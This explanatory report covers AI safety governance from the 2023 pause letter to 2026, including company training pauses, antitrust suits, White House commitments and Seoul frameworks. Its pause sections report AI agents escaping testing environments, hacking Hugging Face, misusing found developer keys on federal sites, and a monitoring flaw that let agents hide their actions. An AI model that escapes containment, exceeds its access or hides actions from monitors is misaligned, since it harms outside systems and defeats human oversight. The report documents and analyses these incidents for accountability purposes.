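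### What governments took from the letter

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Those who signed it said reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Gates, who had declined to sign the pause letter.

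The statement was easier to sign than the open letter because it did not call for any action. David Krueger, the researcher who suggested the idea, hoped that a single sentence would draw broader agreement than a long letter. He was right, but a company could endorse the statement and keep training larger models. Some critics suspected that executives wanted publicity or rules that would favour their own companies. Their signatures are still evidence against the idea that the leading companies carried on because they thought the danger was imaginary.

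Officials responded quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The White House press secretary said that the country had to reduce AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. Both were responding to the statement rather than the pause letter, so their remarks are weak evidence of the letter's influence.

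There is more direct evidence of the letter's influence elsewhere. According to the organisers' FAQs, UNESCO, the UN body for education, science and culture, used the letter within days to urge its members to act faster on AI ethics. In April 2023, a group of European Parliament members working on the AI Act responded to the letter by calling for a global summit on advanced AI. Sunak announced such a summit in June and held it at Bletchley Park in November. He also put Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter, in charge of a new government taskforce on AI.

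The institute probably deserves only part of the credit for this. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already alarmed politicians, and the European Union had been working on the AI Act since 2021. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The letter probably made it easier for officials to discuss extreme risks in public and brought forward the idea of a summit.

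Governments mostly took up the requests at the end of the letter, such as testing, reporting and watermarks, and left out the pause. Italy came closest to stopping a leading developer when its data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. The authority acted on privacy grounds, and its order did not cover training. A year after the letter, the institute complained that companies were making "vast investments in infrastructure to train ever-more giant AI systems".

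### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they had escaped from a testing environment and hacked the servers that ran Hugging Face's service. OpenAI halted part of its training that summer under its own safety framework and stopped again in September.

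Condon (2026) reported the second halt for the Associated Press in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. In one case, the agents found developer keys and used them to access Department of Education data. In another, they took material from the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere online. The agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

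A month later, OpenAI gave a different immediate cause for the pause. In September, a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore began around 20 September and was almost half over when the public learned of it.

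OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped its staff from using them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built offline environments for training and testing, then had its strongest models try to break out of them. The models found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet, using previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI said it fixed the problems before restarting.

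Outsiders could not fully confirm that OpenAI had made its systems safe enough to resume. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified the fixes. The 2023 signatories had asked for a pause that others could check, but outsiders still had to rely largely on OpenAI's own statements about this one.

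Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured security tests. In August it said it had halted external tests of that kind and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

On 30 November, in the second part of an essay on slowing AI development, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

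Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model because it had decided that it needed stronger safeguards and better evidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving models to security and monitoring, planned to move more than 100 other employees, and continued smaller-scale research. Amodei said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

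These pauses were much shorter than the six months the signatories had requested. OpenAI's lasted 11 days, about 6% of that time, and Anthropic's minimum of six weeks is less than a quarter of it. The pauses were also narrower, because each company chose what to stop and when to start again.

### The attempt to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

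The employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make it possible to slow AI development deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to pause. Their request was more modest than the 2023 letter's, but it directly addressed two of the obstacles that letter faced. It also came from inside the companies, and some of the employees were senior enough to influence what their employers did next.

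Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. He proposed that companies let in independent evaluators, coordinate on the pace of progress and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators without waiting for the other companies. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the general direction the same day, within what Berkowitz (2026) called "nine startling hours" in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

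No leading laboratory had endorsed a slowdown in 2023, and now four had done so in one afternoon and evening. But they supported slowing down only in principle, and set no limit on training and no date. Donald Trump dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China "by a lot". The president was now repeating an argument about China from 2023. Amodei had partly accepted it, since he also wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared his plan to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

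Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business was then called. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would give customers less for their money. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September but cite the employees' July statement as evidence that it began earlier.

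The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself, and they have a serious legal argument. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price and argued that such bidding would endanger the public. The court held that competitors cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

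It is less clear that the companies agreed to anything. Four executives publicly approved of a proposal, which is far less than agreeing to a schedule for withholding products. Sharing safety information also restricts competition less than a joint limit on training would. The litigation had not settled the question by mid-November, when a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

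Companies had worried about antitrust law before anyone sued. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described concern inside the laboratories that working together would attract antitrust regulators, and quoted Anthropic's request for official guidance. In June 2026, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* warned that the law might prevent even a coordinated and verified pause. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

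Antitrust law explains hesitation in 2026 better than it explains inaction in 2023. The organisers had asked competitors to make the kind of agreement that the law discourages, but Altman's objections at the time were about technical detail and what would happen after the six months. A company could also have paused alone without breaking antitrust law.

In November, four non-profit organisations sued for the opposite result, asking a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They argue that the companies have endangered public health and interfered with other people's computers, in breach of California's unfair competition law. If both sets of plaintiffs won in full, the companies would have to stop this work and would also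 be barred from agreeing among themselves to stop.

In the second part of his essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require audits and resident evaluators, allow the government to block training or releases, and impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman published their proposal for shared limits on AI's abilities the same day. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. As of early December, no new laws had passed since the first essay, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in the meantime.

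### Accidents and rivals as reasons to stop

In 2023, OpenAI had no breach to fix and no agreed test for ending a pause, and most of the benefit of pausing depended on other companies stopping too. The companies that ignored the letter did stop some of their work in 2026, after their own models broke into other people's systems. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Pausing its own training could prevent another escape even if Google kept going, and its engineers had specific faults to repair before they restarted.

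No leading company is publicly known to have paused because a competitor had moved ahead. ChatGPT made Google release a chatbot sooner, and Chinese progress led American companies to guard their models more closely. By contrast, OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's halt in August all came after the company's own models misbehaved.

These are only three cases at two companies within a few months, and other things had changed since 2023. The models were far more capable, and employees were pressing for restraint. According to the Axios article, many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Microsoft did not withdraw the Bing chatbot after it threatened users in February 2023, but no servers were hacked in that case, so the harm was much smaller. How serious an accident is, and whether it harms outsiders, probably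 matters as much as whether one happens.

If Amodei's account of Anthropic's delay in November is accurate, a company can stop without a specific accident when it thinks its safeguards won't be enough for its next model. He told CBS News in September that he had not fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like. But the decision also followed months of incidents at both companies, which must have affected his view of the danger. Anthropic could also afford to wait because it had raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing 11 days before the announcement.

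Competition seems to have limited what the companies stopped and for how long, even if it did not prevent them from stopping. OpenAI complained about the cost of an 11-day pause, and Anthropic kept its smaller experiments running.

People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about whether it is reasonable to wait for accidents and learn from them. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy there, wrote in the autumn of 2026 that he regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", because it had given companies licence to release products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" replied, in an exchange quoted by the newsletter thezvi, that the approach had been "a massive success". He argued that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry would have learned this by deploying it. The signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted developers to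 establish that a system was safe before training it, whereas Hugging Face found out about OpenAI's agents when they were already on its servers.

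## Did companies keep their 2023 promises to the White House?

Seven AI companies made safety promises to the White House on 21 July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, the largest developers had published evidence that they were keeping most of these promises. Companies that signed later had published far less, and hardly any signatories had shown that they could protect their models from theft. No signatory is known to have renounced the promises, but companies have said little about them since President Joe Biden, who had asked for them, left office.

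### The eight commitments

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. In a document of three pages, they committed to:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Companies would use both their own staff and outside experts, and would look at biological, chemical and radiological dangers, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias.
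2. Share information about dangers with governments and other companies, and set up or join a forum for this.
3. Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including theft by insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify audio and images made by AI.
6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do, which uses suit them, and how they performed in safety tests.
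7. Do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

Outsiders can check whether companies kept some of these promises, such as the one to publish reports on new models. Others are very vague. Under the seventh, for example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children and "empowering trust and safety teams", but nobody specified how much protection or power would be enough.

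The White House set up no system for monitoring what the companies did next. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. But the agency would struggle to prove that a company had failed to empower a team.

### Which models the promises covered, and for how long

The July text's promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Every model already on the market was therefore exempt from these promises, including the ones that had alarmed the government.

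When the next eight companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some scale of ability, and a smaller company whose best model scores 50 builds a new one that scores 65. The July wording would not commit the company to red-teaming the new model or reporting on it publicly, because 65 is below 80, but the September wording would, because 65 is above 50. Most of the September signatories were well behind OpenAI, so the July wording would have committed them to very little.

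If "current" in the July wording meant current at the time of each release, a company that had fallen behind could release more of its models without the promised tests whenever a rival advanced the frontier. Its obligations would shrink just as the pressure to hurry increased. The September wording removed this problem because a rival's progress no longer affected a company's obligations. However, it still let a leading developer release a cheaper model, weaker than its best one, outside the commitments, even if far more people would use the cheaper one.

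The companies also intended the promises to last only until regulations on the same issues came into force. They did not say whose regulations would count, or whether a law on one subject would end only the promise on that subject. Congress has passed no such law. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both require some disclosure about safety, so a company could argue that its promise to publish reports has expired, though no signatory is known to have done so. Neither law replaces all eight commitments.

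### Scores for 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count, and the researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

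Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest until it reached a decision. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. None of the other ten got above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 52% in the published paper and 53% in an earlier version.

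The companies did best on watermarking, with an average of 92%, but this figure is inflated because the researchers automatically gave full marks to the half that made no models producing audio or images. The companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. Without the automatic points, the average across all the commitments falls to about 50%.

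Every company publicly described what its models can do, which also helps sell the models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the dangers named in the commitments. They were also the only two to earn the point for sharing private information with the government, because they had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to new models before release.

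Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues count Palantir among those 11, but their detailed tables automatically give it full marks because it does not develop frontier models. In the tables, ten companies scored zero and the average was 23%. On either count, most signatories had published nothing specific about how they protected their weights.

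Under this commitment, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", as strong as the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers turned that into a single test, which was whether the company ran such a programme for its models or AI services, and then looked for evidence:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that its security standard included an insider risk programme. It got the point.
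- The researchers found no evidence of a programme at OpenAI, so it got zero.
- Amazon had published nothing about insider threats that applied specifically to Nova, its flagship model. It also got zero.
- Nvidia offered related services to its customers but did not clearly say that it used them to protect its own models, and scored zero as well.

Anthropic got its point for writing about a programme. The researchers didn't test whether the programme would catch anybody. OpenAI's zero could mean that it had no programme, or that it had an excellent one it didn't discuss in public.

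### How far the scores show broken promises

A low score for security is weak evidence that a company broke its promise, since only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and have good reason to keep its methods secret from thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but noted that each security indicator had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping an attacker.

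A lack of disclosure matters more under the sixth commitment, because companies had promised to report the safety evaluations they carried out, including tests for dangerous abilities, as far as they responsibly could. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for this. Nvidia, for instance, published safety results for its Nemotron model but none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. These gaps are the paper's best evidence that some signatories fell short.

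Even here, the companies can defend themselves by pointing to the limits in the text. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model without first establishing that the model was powerful enough to be covered. They also applied the same 30 indicators to very different businesses. It made little sense to ask a company that mostly used other people's models to guard weights of its own. Wang and colleagues said this was a flaw in how the White House had designed the commitments.

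Some companies also had less time or less capacity to comply. Apple signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Inflection signed in the first group, but Microsoft hired its leaders and most of its staff in March 2024. Inflection's score of 37% probably reflects that more than any decision to abandon its promises.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues credited a company for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with organisations that fight child abuse, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some of that abuse.

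Companies' own claims of success were even less reliable. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security flaws, but did not say that it covered the company's AI systems.

Wang and colleagues' results cover how companies behaved after ChatGPT but end three weeks before DeepSeek released R1, so they can't show whether R1 made any company less careful.

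### Would the companies have done this anyway?

Companies could keep some of the promises without changing what they did. When the White House announced the commitments, Kevin Roose of the New York Times went through them one by one and called the deal more symbolic than substantive, partly because many of the precautions were already in place. OpenAI, for example, had used outside red-teamers for a long report on GPT-4's risks, published in March 2023, and had started a bug bounty programme in April.

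A year later, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public. She also raised the question of whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments. That can't be answered from the replies, which listed what the companies had done since July 2023 but not what they had been planning before.

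Wang and colleagues could not settle it either, and they clearly gave some points for things that the promises did not cause. Nvidia got its point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event in August 2023, where thousands of people tried to break chatbots. The White House had announced that event in May, and Nvidia did not sign the commitments until September.

The scores also suggest that the companies' existing habits mattered. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. A two-month head start can't explain such a large gap when both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that four of the companies founded five days after the White House announcement, also took the top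 six places.

The promises may have had more influence where companies needed partners. The second commitment called for a forum, and the founders of the Frontier Model Forum were probably already preparing it while they negotiated with the White House. In 2024, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the main industry coalition on labelling AI-generated content. The coalition had existed since 2021, so they could have joined earlier. But 2024 was also a year of major elections, and politicians' worries about faked videos gave the companies another reason to join.

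Government testing is the change most likely to have come from the commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, 13 months after promising to share information with governments. The promise probably made the agreements harder to refuse, but they also depended on the government setting up an institute with staff who could test models. Overall, the commitments seem to have described what the leading companies were already doing and encouraged them slightly to do more of it together.

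### After the change of government

Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The companies' commitments did not depend on that order, and he did not cancel them. But the officials who had negotiated them were gone, and nobody in the new administration had an obvious reason to check whether companies were keeping promises made to Biden.

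In early March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website without announcing it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had noticed the deletion. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company would still honour the commitments. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that Anthropic would add a section showing where its work matched them.

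Anthropic updated the page in July 2026. The page describes the company's safety practices and lists related commitments under most of them. These include the Seoul commitments, a code of conduct from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, and White House promises from 2024 about sexual images. Anthropic does not link any practice to the 2023 White House commitments in these descriptions. It does mention a newer White House programme, the Pledge to America's Youth, under which the company is paying for AI education.

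Anthropic still describes doing most of what it promised in 2023. It says it red-teams its models with outside experts, pays people who find flaws, publishes a system card with each new family of models, and works with the government's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The deletion is therefore better evidence of the company's willingness to be associated with Biden's policy than of its conduct. But it has made that conduct harder to check. Wang and colleagues had praised Anthropic for listing all its commitments beside the actions that met them, and the new descriptions don't mention that the company made the 2023 promises.

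OpenAI has continued to cite White House promises in its own favour. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, OpenAI argued that many parts of a national safety system already existed, citing as an example that leading developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments". The new accord came three months later, so OpenAI was probably referring at least partly to the 2023 text.

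The clearest problem after 2024 was at Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 before publishing a safety report on it. That is hard to reconcile with the promise to report on new models and with Google's promises in Seoul.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed a new set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, all of which except xAI had also signed in 2023. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the White House meeting without signing. Inflection did not sign either, so three of the original seven companies did not join the new accord.

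Alarm over ChatGPT led to the 2023 commitments. The later accord followed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and its terms reflect them. The signatories agreed to four "layers" of control, which Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes in detail. The table compares these layers with the 2023 commitments.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
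|---|---|---|
| When companies check models | Red-teaming for major public releases | Monitoring during both training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication, bias | Biological, chemical and cyber risks, and models getting into other systems in unintended ways |
| Outsiders' role | Experts help to attack the model | An external auditor or evaluator judges whether the company's controls work |
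| Responsibility inside the company | Trust and safety teams, in general terms | A team that checks the controls, and an independent committee of the board |
| Cooperation | Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | Regular meetings between the companies to set standards |
| Theft of model weights | Security measures, including against insiders | None reported |
| Reports to the public | Reports on abilities, limits and safety tests | None reported |
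| Other promises | Rewards for finding flaws, watermarks, research on bias and privacy, AI for social problems | None reported |
| Duration | Until regulation covers the same issues | Whether or not the measures become law |

The accord is stronger than the 2023 promises in some ways. In 2023, companies promised to red-team models for major public releases. That would have done little to prevent OpenAI's agents from escaping a testing environment in July 2026. The new monitoring applies during training, and the companies specifically promised to stop their models from hacking into systems.

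The experts of 2023 were red-teamers, who tried to make the model do something dangerous and reported what happened. The external auditor also has to find out whether the company would have noticed and whether anyone would have acted. The board committee is new. It will receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and it has to make sure the company fixes the problems they find. In 2023, nobody at the top of a company was responsible for the promises.

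The biggest loss is public reporting. Wang and colleagues could score the earlier commitments because companies had published system cards and policies. They recommended that future promises be precise, fitted to each company's role, and open to public verification. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the board, and press accounts of its one-page text mention no promise to publish the findings. The accord also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits, and outsiders might never learn how the audits differed.

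The older promises on weights, watermarks and reporting did not necessarily lapse when the companies signed. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the four layers as additional to any other precautions a company takes. But a company that wanted to let the 2023 commitments fade could now point to a newer, shorter list.

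The government has shown little interest in checking compliance itself. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. In June, Trump had ordered officials to set up a system to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but Newsday reported that developers could choose whether to take part. Two months later, the White House refused to publish its framework for evaluating models, although it had gone through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

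The accord had no public timetable for its main promises until 3 December, when officials met the signatories and agreed on one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report by Semafor that the deadlines cover four central goals. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
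- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date to review whether it is complying with the accord.

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no deadlines. In early December, the first deadline was still almost four weeks away. The companies have promised to announce their plans for internal controls, but Reuters' account of the White House statement mentions no promise to name the auditors or publish their findings.

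## Who met the safety commitments made in Seoul?

In May 2024, ten months after the first White House commitments, 16 AI companies made more demanding promises around the time of a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1. Four more companies signed later. Of the 20 signatories, 12 have published a framework, most of them on time. But at the end of 2025, only six of those frameworks had the promised thresholds and conditions for stopping both development and release.

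### What the companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The UK government called it a world first that companies from the United States, China and the Middle East had agreed to the same safety promises. Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, signed later. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

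Governments had reason to want a written commitment with a deadline. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

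The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered clauses. The first four describe a procedure:

1. The company decides what level of severe risk would be intolerable and sets thresholds there (clause II). A threshold might be the point at which a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon.
2. It assesses each frontier model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training (clause I).
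3. If a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards, and goes ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold (clauses III and IV).
4. If no safeguards can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (clause IV).

In the other clauses, companies promised to keep improving these methods (V), to assign staff and resources to them (VI), to be open with the public about how they were carrying them out (VII), and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing risks (VIII). Clause VII let them withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. In a separate paragraph, they repeated several of the 2023 White House promises, including a promise to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do.

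Clause IV commits companies to pause, with no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds. It could set them so high that no model would ever reach them, and if it sets none, nobody can say when the commitment applies. This commitment, the strongest of them, therefore depended on the companies' frameworks, which had to set the thresholds.

The promises about models also cover only frontier AI, which the signatories defined as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Samsung and Inflection could argue that they had no such model by 2025. But the document they signed set a date for publishing a framework, and they could have published a short one explaining why they thought the promises about models didn't apply to them.

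### Who published a framework

METR, an evaluation organisation that helped develop the idea of safety frameworks, keeps a list of who has published one. The table combines this list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, with the known dates.

| Result | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI |
| Published a draft in February 2025 | xAI |
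| Published after the deadline | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing that METR counts | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. An earlier copy of METR's list, which already included xAI's draft, still had Nvidia among the companies that had published nothing. Nvidia's framework was out by March 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

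R1 does not seem to have deterred companies from publishing safety frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their first in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release. They had presumably written most of the text before they heard of R1, so this is weak evidence about how they would act under later pressure. It does show that the alarm in late January did not make them abandon a promise that was nearly due and easy to keep.

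Almost nothing has changed since then. The number of signatories with a published framework was still 12 in December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) repeated that eight of the 20 had failed to honour the commitment. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. None of the eight is known to have withdrawn its signature.

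### What the frameworks left out

The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later noticed that Anthropic had deleted its White House commitments, published its Seoul Commitment Tracker after the deadline. It compared the frameworks with the promises by grading each of the original 16 signatories on how good its written policy was and, where there was evidence, on whether the company had put it into practice. The grades are therefore partly a matter of opinion.

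The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the 16 companies had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The group credited many of the frameworks with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers. But it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

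Six of the original signatories had published no full framework, so they must be among the ten that fell short. The other four, including Meta and xAI, had therefore published something or were about to, but had not done everything they promised.

In the December edition of its comparison of the frameworks, METR recorded that nine of the 12 set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for not deploying a model, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The companies had promised all three in Seoul. Only the frameworks from Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI included all three, and the same six did in March.

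The other six had different gaps. Amazon and xAI had thresholds and said when they would hold back a release, but not when they would stop developing a model. Magic covered development but not release. Naver had conditions for release and Nvidia for development, but neither had thresholds that METR recognised. Cohere had none of the three, and wrote mainly about risks to its business customers, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

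METR recorded whether each element was present, not whether it was strict enough. A company can pass with a threshold nobody could measure, which helps explain why Meta has all three elements on METR's count but fell short on the Midas Project's. The December count is also out of date for Anthropic, which gave up its central pause promise two months later.

### xAI and Meta

xAI's draft was unusual in proposing numerical thresholds, based on how its Grok models scored on tests of dangerous knowledge. METR noted that most companies did not rely on such numbers. A numerical threshold is easier for outsiders to check than a description, but xAI committed itself to very little if a model crossed one. It wrote that its thresholds and procedures "could be used" to improve safety, and in March METR found no conditions for halting either deployment or development.

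The copy of the draft that METR linked to is dated 20 February 2025 in its file name, ten days after the deadline. An earlier version probably appeared on time, since TechCrunch reported that xAI had promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May. xAI missed that date too, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates the finished framework to 20 August, more than six months after the Paris summit opened.

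The final version of xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR found that it includes conditions for not deploying a model. But the Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that no procedure linked crossing a threshold to a release decision, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and gave the company a failing grade overall. xAI only partly kept its promise to publish a framework, because it published a draft first and the final text late. It has not met clause IV even in its written policy, since METR found no condition under which xAI would stop developing a model.

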